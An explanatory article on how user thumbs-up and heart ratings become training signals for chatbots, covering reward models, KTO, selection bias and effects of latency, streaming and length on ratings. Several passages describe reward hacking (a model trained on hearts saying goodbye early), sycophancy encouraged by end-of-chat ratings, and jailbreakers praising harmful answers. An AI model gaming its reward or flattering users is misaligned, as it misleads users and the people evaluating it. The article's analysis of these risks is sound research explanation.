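# Noisy and confounded user feedback as a training signal for deployed language models

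## How does a user's thumbs-up become a training signal?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write by training on very large amounts of text. Most of these chatbots let people rate an answer with one tap, using a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or, in Meta AI, a heart. Companies use these ratings to check how a product is doing, and some also train later versions of the model on them, so that it gives more of the kind of answers people liked. User feedback is any recorded reaction from an ordinary user that a company could train on. It includes ratings as well as implicit signals, which are things people do after getting an answer, such as copying it or rephrasing their request.

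Annotators, whom companies pay to judge answers under written guidelines, are the older source of human judgement. They cost money and are not the customers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, that ordinary users have goals and values that expert annotators often do not share. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) concede in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind a forerunner of ChatGPT, that their annotators could misread what the person asking had wanted because they had not written the prompts. Users who rate answers to their own prompts avoid this problem because they know what they asked for.

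Users also keep giving ratings for as long as the product runs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes yes-or-no feedback as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons between answers. Ratings are also commercially attractive. Han and colleagues report that, among new Meta AI users, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and happy users may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using the product.

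Ratings are plentiful only for a company that already has a product with a huge number of users. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training set correspond to roughly 100 million messages.

### From the tap to a labelled example

A thumbs-up carries very little information, but the company stores a good deal of data with it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for its commercial products. The company keeps the whole conversation and its settings for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and does not combine it with that person's other conversations. Separating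 the feedback from the user's identity and other conversations protects the user, but it probably also makes it harder for the model's trainers to notice that one person dislikes nearly everything.

Next the company decides which conversations to keep. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta first filters the traffic for privacy and safety, then drops near-duplicate prompts, then adjusts the mix so that no single character supplies more than 3% of the conversations and at least 10% of the sample is opening turns.

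What remains becomes a set of labelled examples. Each has a conversation up to some point, the answer the model gave, and a label of 1 or 0. The 1 is easy: someone tapped the button. The 0 involves a choice. A developer working with thumbs can reserve it for thumbs-down. Han and colleagues gave a 0 to answers without a heart, which lumps together people who hated the answer and people who liked it and went on with their day. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, put the difficulty into one line:

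$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T$$

Here $Y$ is the logged reaction, $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked the answer, and $T$ is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it. $Y$ is 1 only when both $Y^{*}$ and $T$ are 1. In the paper's example, people copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a line of friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. The same reasoning applies to hearts, so a missing reaction does not necessarily mean the user disliked the answer.

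Hearts are also so rare that a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". Han and colleagues therefore oversampled answers with hearts until they made up 10% of a set of one million examples.

### Turning labels into a score

Training a language model on feedback requires a score for every answer it generates during training, including vast numbers that no user ever sees. Asking people to rate them all would take too much time and money, as the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023) explains, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human verdict. They usually build it by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, the reward. A reward model that predicts a user's reaction rather than an annotator's judgement is a user-signal model.

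For single ratings the standard training rule is binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = -\Big(s \log \sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(u(x,y))\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is the answer, and $s$ is the label, which is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. The model gives the answer a raw score, $u(x,y)$, and the function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts that score into a predicted probability of a thumbs-up. $L$ is the loss, a penalty that training minimizes on average, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. Because $s$ is either 1 or 0, only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given answer. For example, a raw score of 2 gives a predicted probability of 0.88. If the user tapped thumbs-up, the penalty is 0.13. If the label is 0, the penalty is 2.13, and training lowers the score for similar answers.

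Hired annotators give more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors also recorded specific faults, such as invented facts or harmful advice. Even so, two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time, so inconsistency is not unique to users.

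Almost none of this applies to a thumbs-up. The user usually sees one answer and can't tell whether a better one was available. Nobody has told her what the button is for, the company does not choose who presses it, and she rarely gives a reason. The developer also loses some control over the data. Nie and colleagues filter their annotators' pairs by the difference in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model does not simply learn to favour long or decorated answers, but a developer cannot apply this filter to a single rated answer because there is no second answer to compare it with.

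For pairs, the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In this formula, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y_l$ is the one she rejected, both replies to the same conversation $x$. The reward model's score is $r$, and $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as before. Here it gives the predicted probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$, which is 0.5 if the two scores are equal and 0.88 if $y_w$ scores 2 higher.

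The pairwise formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores changes nothing. So if a cheerful topic raises both scores equally, the effect cancels out. Cross-entropy on single ratings has no second score to subtract, so any effect of the topic or the user's mood on the rating is mixed in with the quality of the answer.

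A thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. Han and colleagues tried to measure how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public dataset of paired answers about helpfulness, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the remaining answers 1 or 0 according to whether the annotator had preferred them. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This suggests that the single-answer format can work, but it is weak evidence about user ratings because every label came from an annotator who had seen both answers. Real ratings also often come at the end of a long exchange, and it can be unclear whether the user was rating the last answer or something earlier.

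### Making high-scoring answers more likely

With a reward model in hand, the developer can change the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of this stage, reinforcement learning. The language model receives a prompt and writes several answers, the reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds the model's habits shift. In the usual formulation, training maximises

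$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and the model's own answers, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart in the probabilities they give to answers, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that second term, a model can chase the score into text that no longer reads as sensible language.

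By this point, the user's tap contributes only slightly to one of several scores. In Meta's experiments with heart reactions, the user-signal model had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Nie and colleagues kept user signals in a supporting role because the signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering. They used their thumbs-up predictor only to help choose training examples. The system generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a threshold. The chatbot is then trained to imitate that answer.

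Because the reward predicts whether a user will tap, the chatbot can raise it without making the improvement the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. For instance, users tend to give hearts to farewells, so a model trained strongly to collect hearts may start saying goodbye too soon.

A developer can also do without the reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues, adjusts the chatbot directly on single answers labelled good or bad. For each answer it computes $r_\theta = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, which is positive if the model in training makes the answer more probable than the frozen copy does. It then compares $r_\theta$ with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the copy in general. The loss for a good answer is $\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta -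 z_0))\big)$, which falls as $r_\theta$ rises above $z_0$. The loss for a bad answer is $\lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta))\big)$, which falls as $r_\theta$ sinks below $z_0$. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss levels off, and the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With one good example for every ten bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each good one ten to fifteen times as heavily. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

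In tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a popular method that also skips the reward model but needs pairs of answers. With one 7-billion-parameter model, it still did so after researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. Because the curve flattens at both ends, an answer whose label conflicts sharply with what the model already does has little influence. This limits the harm from mistaken labels, but it can also keep the model from learning from correct labels on hard examples. The tests used public research datasets rather than feedback from a live product, so they don't show how well KTO handles real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to another family of language models.

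### Four routes to the same thumbs-down

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether 1900 was a leap year. The chatbot correctly answers that it was not, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The user taps thumbs-down. The log contains the question, the correct answer and a 0 for the thumbs-down, but at least four different situations could have produced the same entry.

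Perhaps the user's thumb slipped, which could have happened with any answer. Rating errors like this, which are unrelated to the content of the answer, are called label noise. They make the data less informative but do not favour one kind of answer over another.

A user may also give a thumbs-down because the answer took twenty seconds to appear. If the chatbot is slower when it works through a problem, its careful answers will get more thumbs-downs, and a reward model that receives only the text can't separate the effect of the care from the effect of the delay. The wait is a confounder, something other than quality that affects ratings and varies with features of the answer. A user's traits can also be confounders. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon. Their expertise affects both the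 answers they get and the ratings they give, and the same text might put off a patient.

Or she may have told a colleague that 1900 was a leap year and was unhappy to learn that it wasn't. Her rating then accurately reflects her displeasure, but the developer wants correct answers and the reward measures approval. This mismatch is called misspecification, and collecting more ratings of the same kind will not fix it.

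Finally, she may have found the answer too curt, which is a fair complaint, while two hundred other people who asked the same thing that day were satisfied and closed the window without rating. Selection bias is the distortion that arises because rated answers, and the users who rate, differ from the rest. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes it with two yes-or-no variables: $Y$, whether a person would find the answer satisfactory, and $R$, whether anyone rates it. A developer wants to know $P(Y=1)$, the share of all answers that satisfy, but the average rating estimates $P(Y=1 \mid R=1)$, the share among rated answers. If 80% of answers satisfy but a dissatisfied user is ten times as likely to rate, only 29% of the ratings will be thumbs-up. The paper cites a deployed system where the ratings implied 34% quality and the corrected figure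 was 83%. The corrected figure appears to be a statistical reconstruction, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

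## Who rates answers, and when?

How much selection bias distorts ratings depends on how many people rate answers and why. Most people never rate an answer. In Meta AI, about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. To give one, the user has to press and hold an answer and then select the heart, which takes more effort than tapping a visible button.

Visible buttons draw ratings somewhat more often, at least at Google. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied an AI coding assistant that Google's own programmers use, with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down next to every answer. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least roughly two-thirds of the developers rated nothing. The study included only developers who had made more than ten requests, so none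 of them had tried the tool once and left. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to motivation, because rating an answer means interrupting your work. Morandi and Viswanathan give a range of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems, though it comes from an earlier document of their own.

People who don't tap a button may still react in writing. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such reactions in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. They sampled 10,000 follow-up messages and had a language model classify them. About 82% carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Satisfied users mostly just make their next request. When the researchers read 200 of the messages themselves, about 86% of those without explicit feedback were new requests.

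The 82% figure depends heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations in full and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing detail as negative feedback. Their sample is tiny, but they too found that praise is rare, so a developer who wants positive examples has very few to choose from under either definition.

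The share of positive ratings can differ greatly between deployed systems. Morandi and Viswanathan build their method on the assumption that people mostly rate in order to complain, and in the deployed system they cite, only 34% of the ratings were positive. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Claude from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The monthly share rose from about 76% to about 84%. Claude may have improved, but software development also made up a shrinking part of the rated conversations, and the raters may have changed. The researchers warn that people choose whether to rate and may favour answers that were unusually good or bad. Their monthly totals are almost identical, which suggests a fixed-size sample, so the data can't be used to work out what share of Claude's answers people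 rate.

### When people tap the button

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict a thumbs-up on Meta's AI characters and found four biases in the models. Because of these biases and the failure of version 12 of their chatbot, they used the models only to help choose training examples. They describe each bias in a sentence or two and give no counts.

**Users rate the final answer and leave clarifying questions unrated.** Suppose a user asks a travel-guide character to plan a weekend in Lisbon. The character asks about her budget and whether she likes museums. She replies, gets a good itinerary and gives it a thumbs-up. The question that made the itinerary good gets no rating, and because a missing reaction counts as 0, it looks like a failure in the training data. Nie and colleagues found that their thumbs-up models favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Training a chatbot on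 such a score would encourage it to guess the budget and write the whole itinerary straight away.

**Users rate at the end of a chat.** Suppose a user spends half an hour telling a chatbot character about a bad week at work and gets sensible advice about talking to her manager. The character then tells her she is a wonderful person and wishes her good night, and she taps thumbs-up on that message. She is probably rating the whole conversation, but the label is attached to the message with the compliment. Nie and colleagues connect this habit to sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in Meta AI, a general assistant, where messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart.

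The balance of positive and negative labels differs by task. Nie and colleagues give romantic role-play and image generation as examples, but don't say which gets better ratings. Suppose the two tasks supply equal numbers of ratings, and 90% are thumbs-up in role-play but only 60% in image generation. A reward model that predicts a 75% chance of a thumbs-up for every answer has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.56. If it learns to recognise the task but still ignores the answer, the loss falls to 0.50. Training therefore pushes the model to predict higher ratings for romantic role-play, regardless of the quality of the answer.

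Ratings of ChatGPT also vary with the task. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025, quoted in National Review), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that users consistently gave better direct feedback on "Asking" messages, in which they want information or advice. ChatGPT may be better at these, or people may be easier to please when they ask a question than when they need a finished piece of work.

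**A user's mood from earlier turns can affect how he rates an answer.** Suppose a user has spent ten messages joking with a pirate character and telling it how funny it is. He then asks for the plot of *Treasure Island*, gets a muddled summary, and taps thumbs-up anyway because he is enjoying himself. A model trained to predict ratings from many such conversations can learn that a cheerful history predicts a thumbs-up. It will then give the muddled summary a high score almost regardless of its quality.

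Some of these biases probably do more damage than others. When training compares several answers to the same prompt, the effects of task and mood largely cancel, as they do when annotators compare pairs, although the reward model has still learned less about the answers. A preference for farewells over questions doesn't cancel, because one answer to a prompt can include a farewell while another includes a clarifying question.

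Task and mood matter more when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only answers that score above a threshold. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem even with a reward model trained on annotators' judgements. They tried to find difficult training prompts by selecting those whose answers had low average scores. But longer conversations got lower scores regardless of difficulty, and the selection ended up with four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. They switched to selecting prompts whose answers varied widely in score.

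The thumbs-up model's scores still carried useful information. In a small study, they correlated strongly with the annotator-trained model's scores and rose over successive versions of the chatbot. It is unclear how far the four biases extend beyond entertainment, since a programmer who gets working code, for example, may close the window without saying goodbye.

### Which prompts draw praise

Ratings also depend on what people ask for. Liu and colleagues compared prompts that led to praise in the user's next message, prompts that led to negative feedback, and prompts picked at random. They took 1,000 of each kind from WildChat and 1,000 of each from LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people test and compare chatbots.

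An automatic toxicity scorer rated the prompts that drew praise as slightly more toxic than random ones in both LMSYS and WildChat. The researchers read through these prompts and found that users tend to praise a model when it goes along with an inappropriate request instead of refusing. Prompts that drew negative feedback were also slightly more toxic than random ones in LMSYS, but did not differ significantly in WildChat.

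The researchers also scored prompts on seven criteria, such as whether the request is specific, requires expert knowledge or reflects a real-world problem.

| Average prompt quality (0 to 1) | Random | Drew negative feedback | Drew praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 0.311 | 0.231 | 0.181 |
| WildChat | 0.314 | 0.317 | 0.331 |

In LMSYS, the prompts that drew praise were the worst of the three groups. Many came from people trying to jailbreak the model (get it to break its safety rules), who praised it to encourage it to go further. A system that treats all praise as a sign of quality would count this praise in favour of the harmful answer before it.

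In WildChat, the prompts that drew praise scored highest. Their whole advantage comes from one criterion, creativity, where they scored 0.546 against 0.236 for random prompts. Without creativity, their average would be 0.295 against 0.327. They were less specific than random prompts and asked for less technical accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildChat users may be praising good responses to concrete, challenging requests, but the result may mostly mean that people who ask for stories thank the model more often.

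Liu and colleagues also checked whether refusals explain the negative feedback. Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, which is too few to account for most complaints. The rate did not differ meaningfully between responses that drew praise, those that drew negative feedback and random ones. This is much weaker evidence about how people react when a model does refuse. With 1,000 responses per group, a rate below 1% means fewer than ten refusals in each WildChat group, so only a very large difference would show up. However, Peng and colleagues found that users gave negative feedback to a model that had correctly refused a sensitive request, and Han and colleagues found that their heart predictor sometimes penalised valid refusals.

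A bigger weakness of the comparisons involving praise is that a language model decided which messages were praise. When Liu and colleagues tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand, only about a quarter of the messages it flagged as praise were praise, and it missed about two-thirds of the real praise. Random mistakes would make the groups look more alike, so the true differences would be larger than the measured ones, but these mistakes may not be random. The study is also about written praise, and people who type "great job" may differ from people who tap a thumb. The jailbreak examples are more convincing than the averages because the researchers read those conversations themselves. Their later attempts to train models on this kind of feedback gave mixed results.

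### Giving rare ratings more weight

Some of these distortions can be corrected. If companionship chats attract ten times as many ratings as factual questions, a company can see that in its logs and count each rating of a factual answer ten times as heavily. This is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the chance that an answer gets a rating, and each rating counts in proportion to one divided by that chance. The idea comes from survey statistics. Researchers in search and recommendation use it because their data have the same problem: people mostly click on results near the top of the page, and mostly rate films they chose to watch. To estimate the share of answers that satisfy users, the formula is

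$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,R_i=1}\frac{Y_i}{s_i}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, rated or not, and the sum runs over the rated ones, where $R_i = 1$. $Y_i$ is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and $s_i$ is the chance that answer $i$ gets a rating. A developer can also multiply each example's penalty by $1/s_i$ in training.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a day:

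| | Answers | Satisfied users | Chance of a rating | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 8,000 | 60% | 1% | 48 | 32 |
| Companionship | 2,000 | 90% | 10% | 180 | 20 |

The company sees 228 thumbs-up among 280 ratings, or 81%, but only 66% of users are satisfied. The ratings overstate satisfaction because companionship users, who are happier, rate much more often. Weighting corrects this by counting each thumbs-up on a factual answer as 100 answers and each one on a companionship answer as 10. That gives 4,800 plus 1,800, or 6,600 satisfied users out of 10,000, which matches the true 66%.

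Weighting can work here because the chance of a rating depends only on the kind of conversation, which the company can observe. The company could also weight by an answer's position in a chat to correct for the extra ratings people give when saying goodbye. But if an answer has a 0.1% chance of being rated, a single rating counts for 1,000 answers, so a few stray taps can move the estimate a lot.

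The method fails when the chance of a rating depends on whether the user was satisfied. Suppose satisfied users rate 0.5% of factual answers and dissatisfied users rate 1.75%. The 4,800 satisfied users then give 24 thumbs-up and the 3,200 dissatisfied users give 56 thumbs-down. That is still 80 ratings for 8,000 answers, so the company calculates the same 1% chance of a rating and the same weight of 100. It concludes that 2,400 factual answers satisfied users, when 4,800 did. Its overall estimate drops to 42%, which is further from the truth than the unweighted 81%.

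The correct weight for those thumbs-up would be 200, but the company can't work that out from its logs. If only 30% of the factual answers had satisfied users, and all users, satisfied or not, had rated 1% of the time, the logs would contain the same 24 thumbs-up and 56 thumbs-down. More ratings wouldn't help, because both situations would produce the same proportions.

What the company needs to know is how much more likely a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one. Call that ratio $\kappa$. If $p$ is the share of ratings that are positive and $q$ is the true share of satisfied users, then for any group of similar answers

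$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \kappa\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.3 and $\kappa$ is 3.5, so $q$ is 0.6. For the Claude ratings as a whole, 79.8% of which were positive, the formula allows a wide range of satisfaction rates. If dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied users, about 92% of answers would have satisfied people. If satisfied users were three times as likely to rate, the figure would be about 57%.

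Morandi and Viswanathan tested weighting by topic in a simulation. They treated GPT-4's existing scores for about 10,000 answers as the truth and generated artificial ratings for 18 groups of topics. When satisfaction had no effect on who rated, weighting gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true quality. But when dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate, weighting raised the estimate only from 26% to 38%, still far below the true quality of 62%.

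Their own method adds a starting guess that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate. It estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. That is much closer, but the guess suited the simulation, in which satisfied users rated 7% of the time on average and dissatisfied users were between one and ten times as likely to rate. When the researchers removed the effect of satisfaction on whether users rated, the same method was off by 12.5 points, while the raw ratings were off by only 2.5.

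Morandi and Viswanathan argue that any company can estimate these numbers from its own feedback data. This seems too optimistic. A company can see its ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, but that ratio depends on both how many answers were bad and how eager people are to complain. To separate the two, it would need outside information, such as a survey asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, and even that only works if most of them reply.

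## How do waiting time, layout and length change a rating?

Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would depend on how quickly the answers arrived, how they looked and how long they were, as well as on what they said. Waiting time is the simplest of these to test, because it can be varied without changing a word of the answer.

In a company's logs, though, response speed is correlated with content. Long answers take longer to generate, hard questions get long answers, and models that reason before replying are both slower and more capable. To isolate the effect of waiting time, researchers need delays that vary for reasons unrelated to the content.

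A wait also has two parts. The user waits for the first word to appear, then watches the rest arrive a few words at a time, which is called streaming. A delay in one part may affect the rating differently from a delay in the other.

### The wait before the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied only the delay before the first word of an answer. They had 240 adults in the United States do three writing or advice tasks with the help of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every answer, after which the text streamed at the same pace for everyone. At the end, participants rated the answers on seven scales, each from 1 to 7.

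People rated the fastest answers the least thoughtful, at an average of 5.76, compared with 6.09 for answers that began after 9 seconds and 6.11 for those that began after 20. They also rated the fastest answers less useful than the 9-second answers (6.19 against 6.44), while the 20-second answers did not differ significantly in usefulness from either group. Delay had no detectable effect on the other five scales, which included clarity and trust. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 7% described it as frustrating or disruptive.

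The differences are small, a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and the usefulness result (p = 0.028) would not be significant after correcting for the seven scales tested. Participants also read different texts, because they wrote their own prompts and GPT-4o answered them live, although random assignment should even that out on average. They were paid to finish, so they had a reason to put up with a 20-second wait that a person at work might not have.

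What users see during the wait may also affect ratings. *Explaining the Wait* calls earlier studies of chatbot response speed inconclusive and suggests that people may have had no cue for interpreting the delay. Tan and colleagues showed only a pulsing cursor. Some commercial chatbots display a "thinking" label or part of the model's reasoning, which could make a long wait seem more worthwhile.

### The same text, written out or shown at once

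A much larger effect comes from a cost-saving measure on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote for the better one. From March 2026, when a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either replayed a stored answer or had the model write a new one. The programmers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming, but the server cut the pauses short, so a typical replay filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a typical new answer.

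Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used this draw as an experiment, leaving out tied votes. Among answers to the same prompt, being replayed all at once lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points. The 265 texts that received votes in both forms won 57% of them when visitors watched the text being written and 29% when it appeared all at once.

Visitors could attach reasons to their votes, and the reasons they gave were about content. They were 21 points less likely to call a replayed answer complete, 13 points more likely to call it superficial and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. The differences were similar when the researchers compared identical texts. A developer who collects reasons along with ratings therefore can't assume that an answer marked "incomplete" is missing something.

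Visitors could also give each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The first row of this table shows the observed rates when both answers streamed, and the other rows adjust those rates by the estimated effects of a replay.

| How the answers appeared | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both streamed | 5.6% | 1.5% | 79% |
| Both at once | 4.2% | 2.4% | 64% |
| This one at once, the other streamed | 2.6% | 3.6% | 42% |

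The middle row matters most for an ordinary chatbot, which shows one answer at a time. Part of the penalty comes from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that is visibly still being written, but part remains when nothing on the screen is moving. A reward model given only the text has no information about what caused the penalty.

It's not clear why people rate text lower when it appears all at once. They may give credit for work they can see, which consumer researchers call the labour illusion. Or they may find streaming text easier to follow and be more likely to skim a full block.

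An experiment by Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, gives some support to the second explanation. They showed 297 people fixed passages of AI-written text and randomly paired each passage with a display style. Some passages appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, while others filled in backwards or in random order. People rated the text's quality highest at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than most people read, and also found that speed the most comfortable. But display style explained only about 2% of the variation in quality ratings, while comfort explained 19%. One participant liked the slow display because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", so some people seem to infer effort.

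The gap on compar:IA is far larger, and the setting may partly explain why. Visitors there chose between two answers, so even a slight preference could decide a vote. The prompts that qualified for a replay were also unusual. Many were short questions that many visitors typed in the same words, such as what the capital of France is, and a single prompt supplied 19% of the qualifying answers. But the penalty was at least as large for long answers as for short ones, so trivial questions don't account for it.

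### The total time

compar:IA also provides evidence on answers that stream but take longer than usual to finish. Chen and colleagues looked at about 324,000 conversations in which both answers streamed. The typical answer took 20 seconds. To separate the wait from the content, they measured how slowly each model was running for other visitors on the same day, and used only the delays that this congestion explained. This is an instrumental-variable estimate. It works if a busy server affects visitors only by making them wait.

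Slower answers did not win more votes. The 95% interval for the effect of doubling the waiting time runs from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4, so voters are unlikely to reward apparent deliberation by much. The thumbs-down rate rose by an estimated 0.4 points or so with each doubling, from a base of roughly 2.8%, with no clear change in thumbs-up. The models also reasoned slightly less during congestion, so worse answers may explain a little of the increase in thumbs-down.

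Long waits also drove people away. Each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. In a separate comparison, most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. A similar effect appeared in 4.4 million WildChat replies, but the congestion estimate for the newer GPT-4-class models was too uncertain to show any effect. People who leave can't rate later answers, so slow servers affect which answers get rated as well as how people rate them.

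None of these studies isolates the effect of the wait before the first word on thumbs ratings. Tan and colleagues varied that wait but used survey scales, and compar:IA collected thumbs ratings, but on a site that shows two answers side by side. WildChat users gave no ratings. A user could plausibly give a correct answer a thumbs-down because it took twenty seconds to start, but these studies don't show how often that happens.

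### How comparison sites handle speed

Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that faster answers may seem more fluent or reliable, whatever their quality. The replay results suggest the opposite, at least for text that appears instantly. Termignon and colleagues also write that the site shows both answers at the same time, once the models have generated them. But Chen and colleagues, who read the site's source code, report that both answers appear once both models have started, and that each then streams at its own pace. If so, visitors could still see which model was faster.

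Other platforms hide the difference in waiting time completely. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor add-on that offers programmers two suggested completions and counts the one they accept as a vote. The add-on waits for both suggestions to finish before showing either. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site that also runs the code and shows visitors nothing until both programs have been written and run.

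Showing both answers at the same time stops the faster model from gaining an advantage, but everyone then waits for the slower one. Chi and colleagues found that programmers were less likely to accept either suggestion when the pair took longer to arrive. The team therefore chose fast pairs of models more often, which cut the typical wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. An ordinary chatbot can't use this method because it shows only one answer, but the company can record how long each rated answer took and whether it streamed.

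### Length and layout

Longer answers tend to win comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of models on compar:IA, an answer won nearly 10 percentage points more often when it was twice as long as the other than when both were the same length. Termignon and colleagues suspect that confident answers and answers with more emojis also have an advantage, even when their information is no better, but they give no measurements.

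Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who also studied the replays, measured these associations in more detail in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 29,347 of these rated answers, from 21 models.

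For each answer, the researchers computed twelve features from the text, such as the number of words and the number of lines with lists, headings or bold type. They then fitted this equation:

$$\text{rating} = C + M + P + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2 + \dots + b_{12} z_{12} + e$$

Here $C$ accounts for everything that answers in one conversation share, including the prompt, the participant and his mood. $M$ accounts for the average advantage of the model that wrote the answer, and $P$ for that of the answer's position on the screen. The variables $z_1$ to $z_{12}$ are the amounts of the twelve features in the answer, measured in standard deviations, and $e$ is whatever remains unexplained. Each $b$ is the change in rating points associated with an increase of one standard deviation in a feature. One standard deviation is roughly the typical difference between answers to the same prompt.

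| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

The figure for length therefore comes from comparing answers to the same prompt, rated by the same person, after adjusting for which model wrote them, where they appeared and how they differed on the other eleven features.

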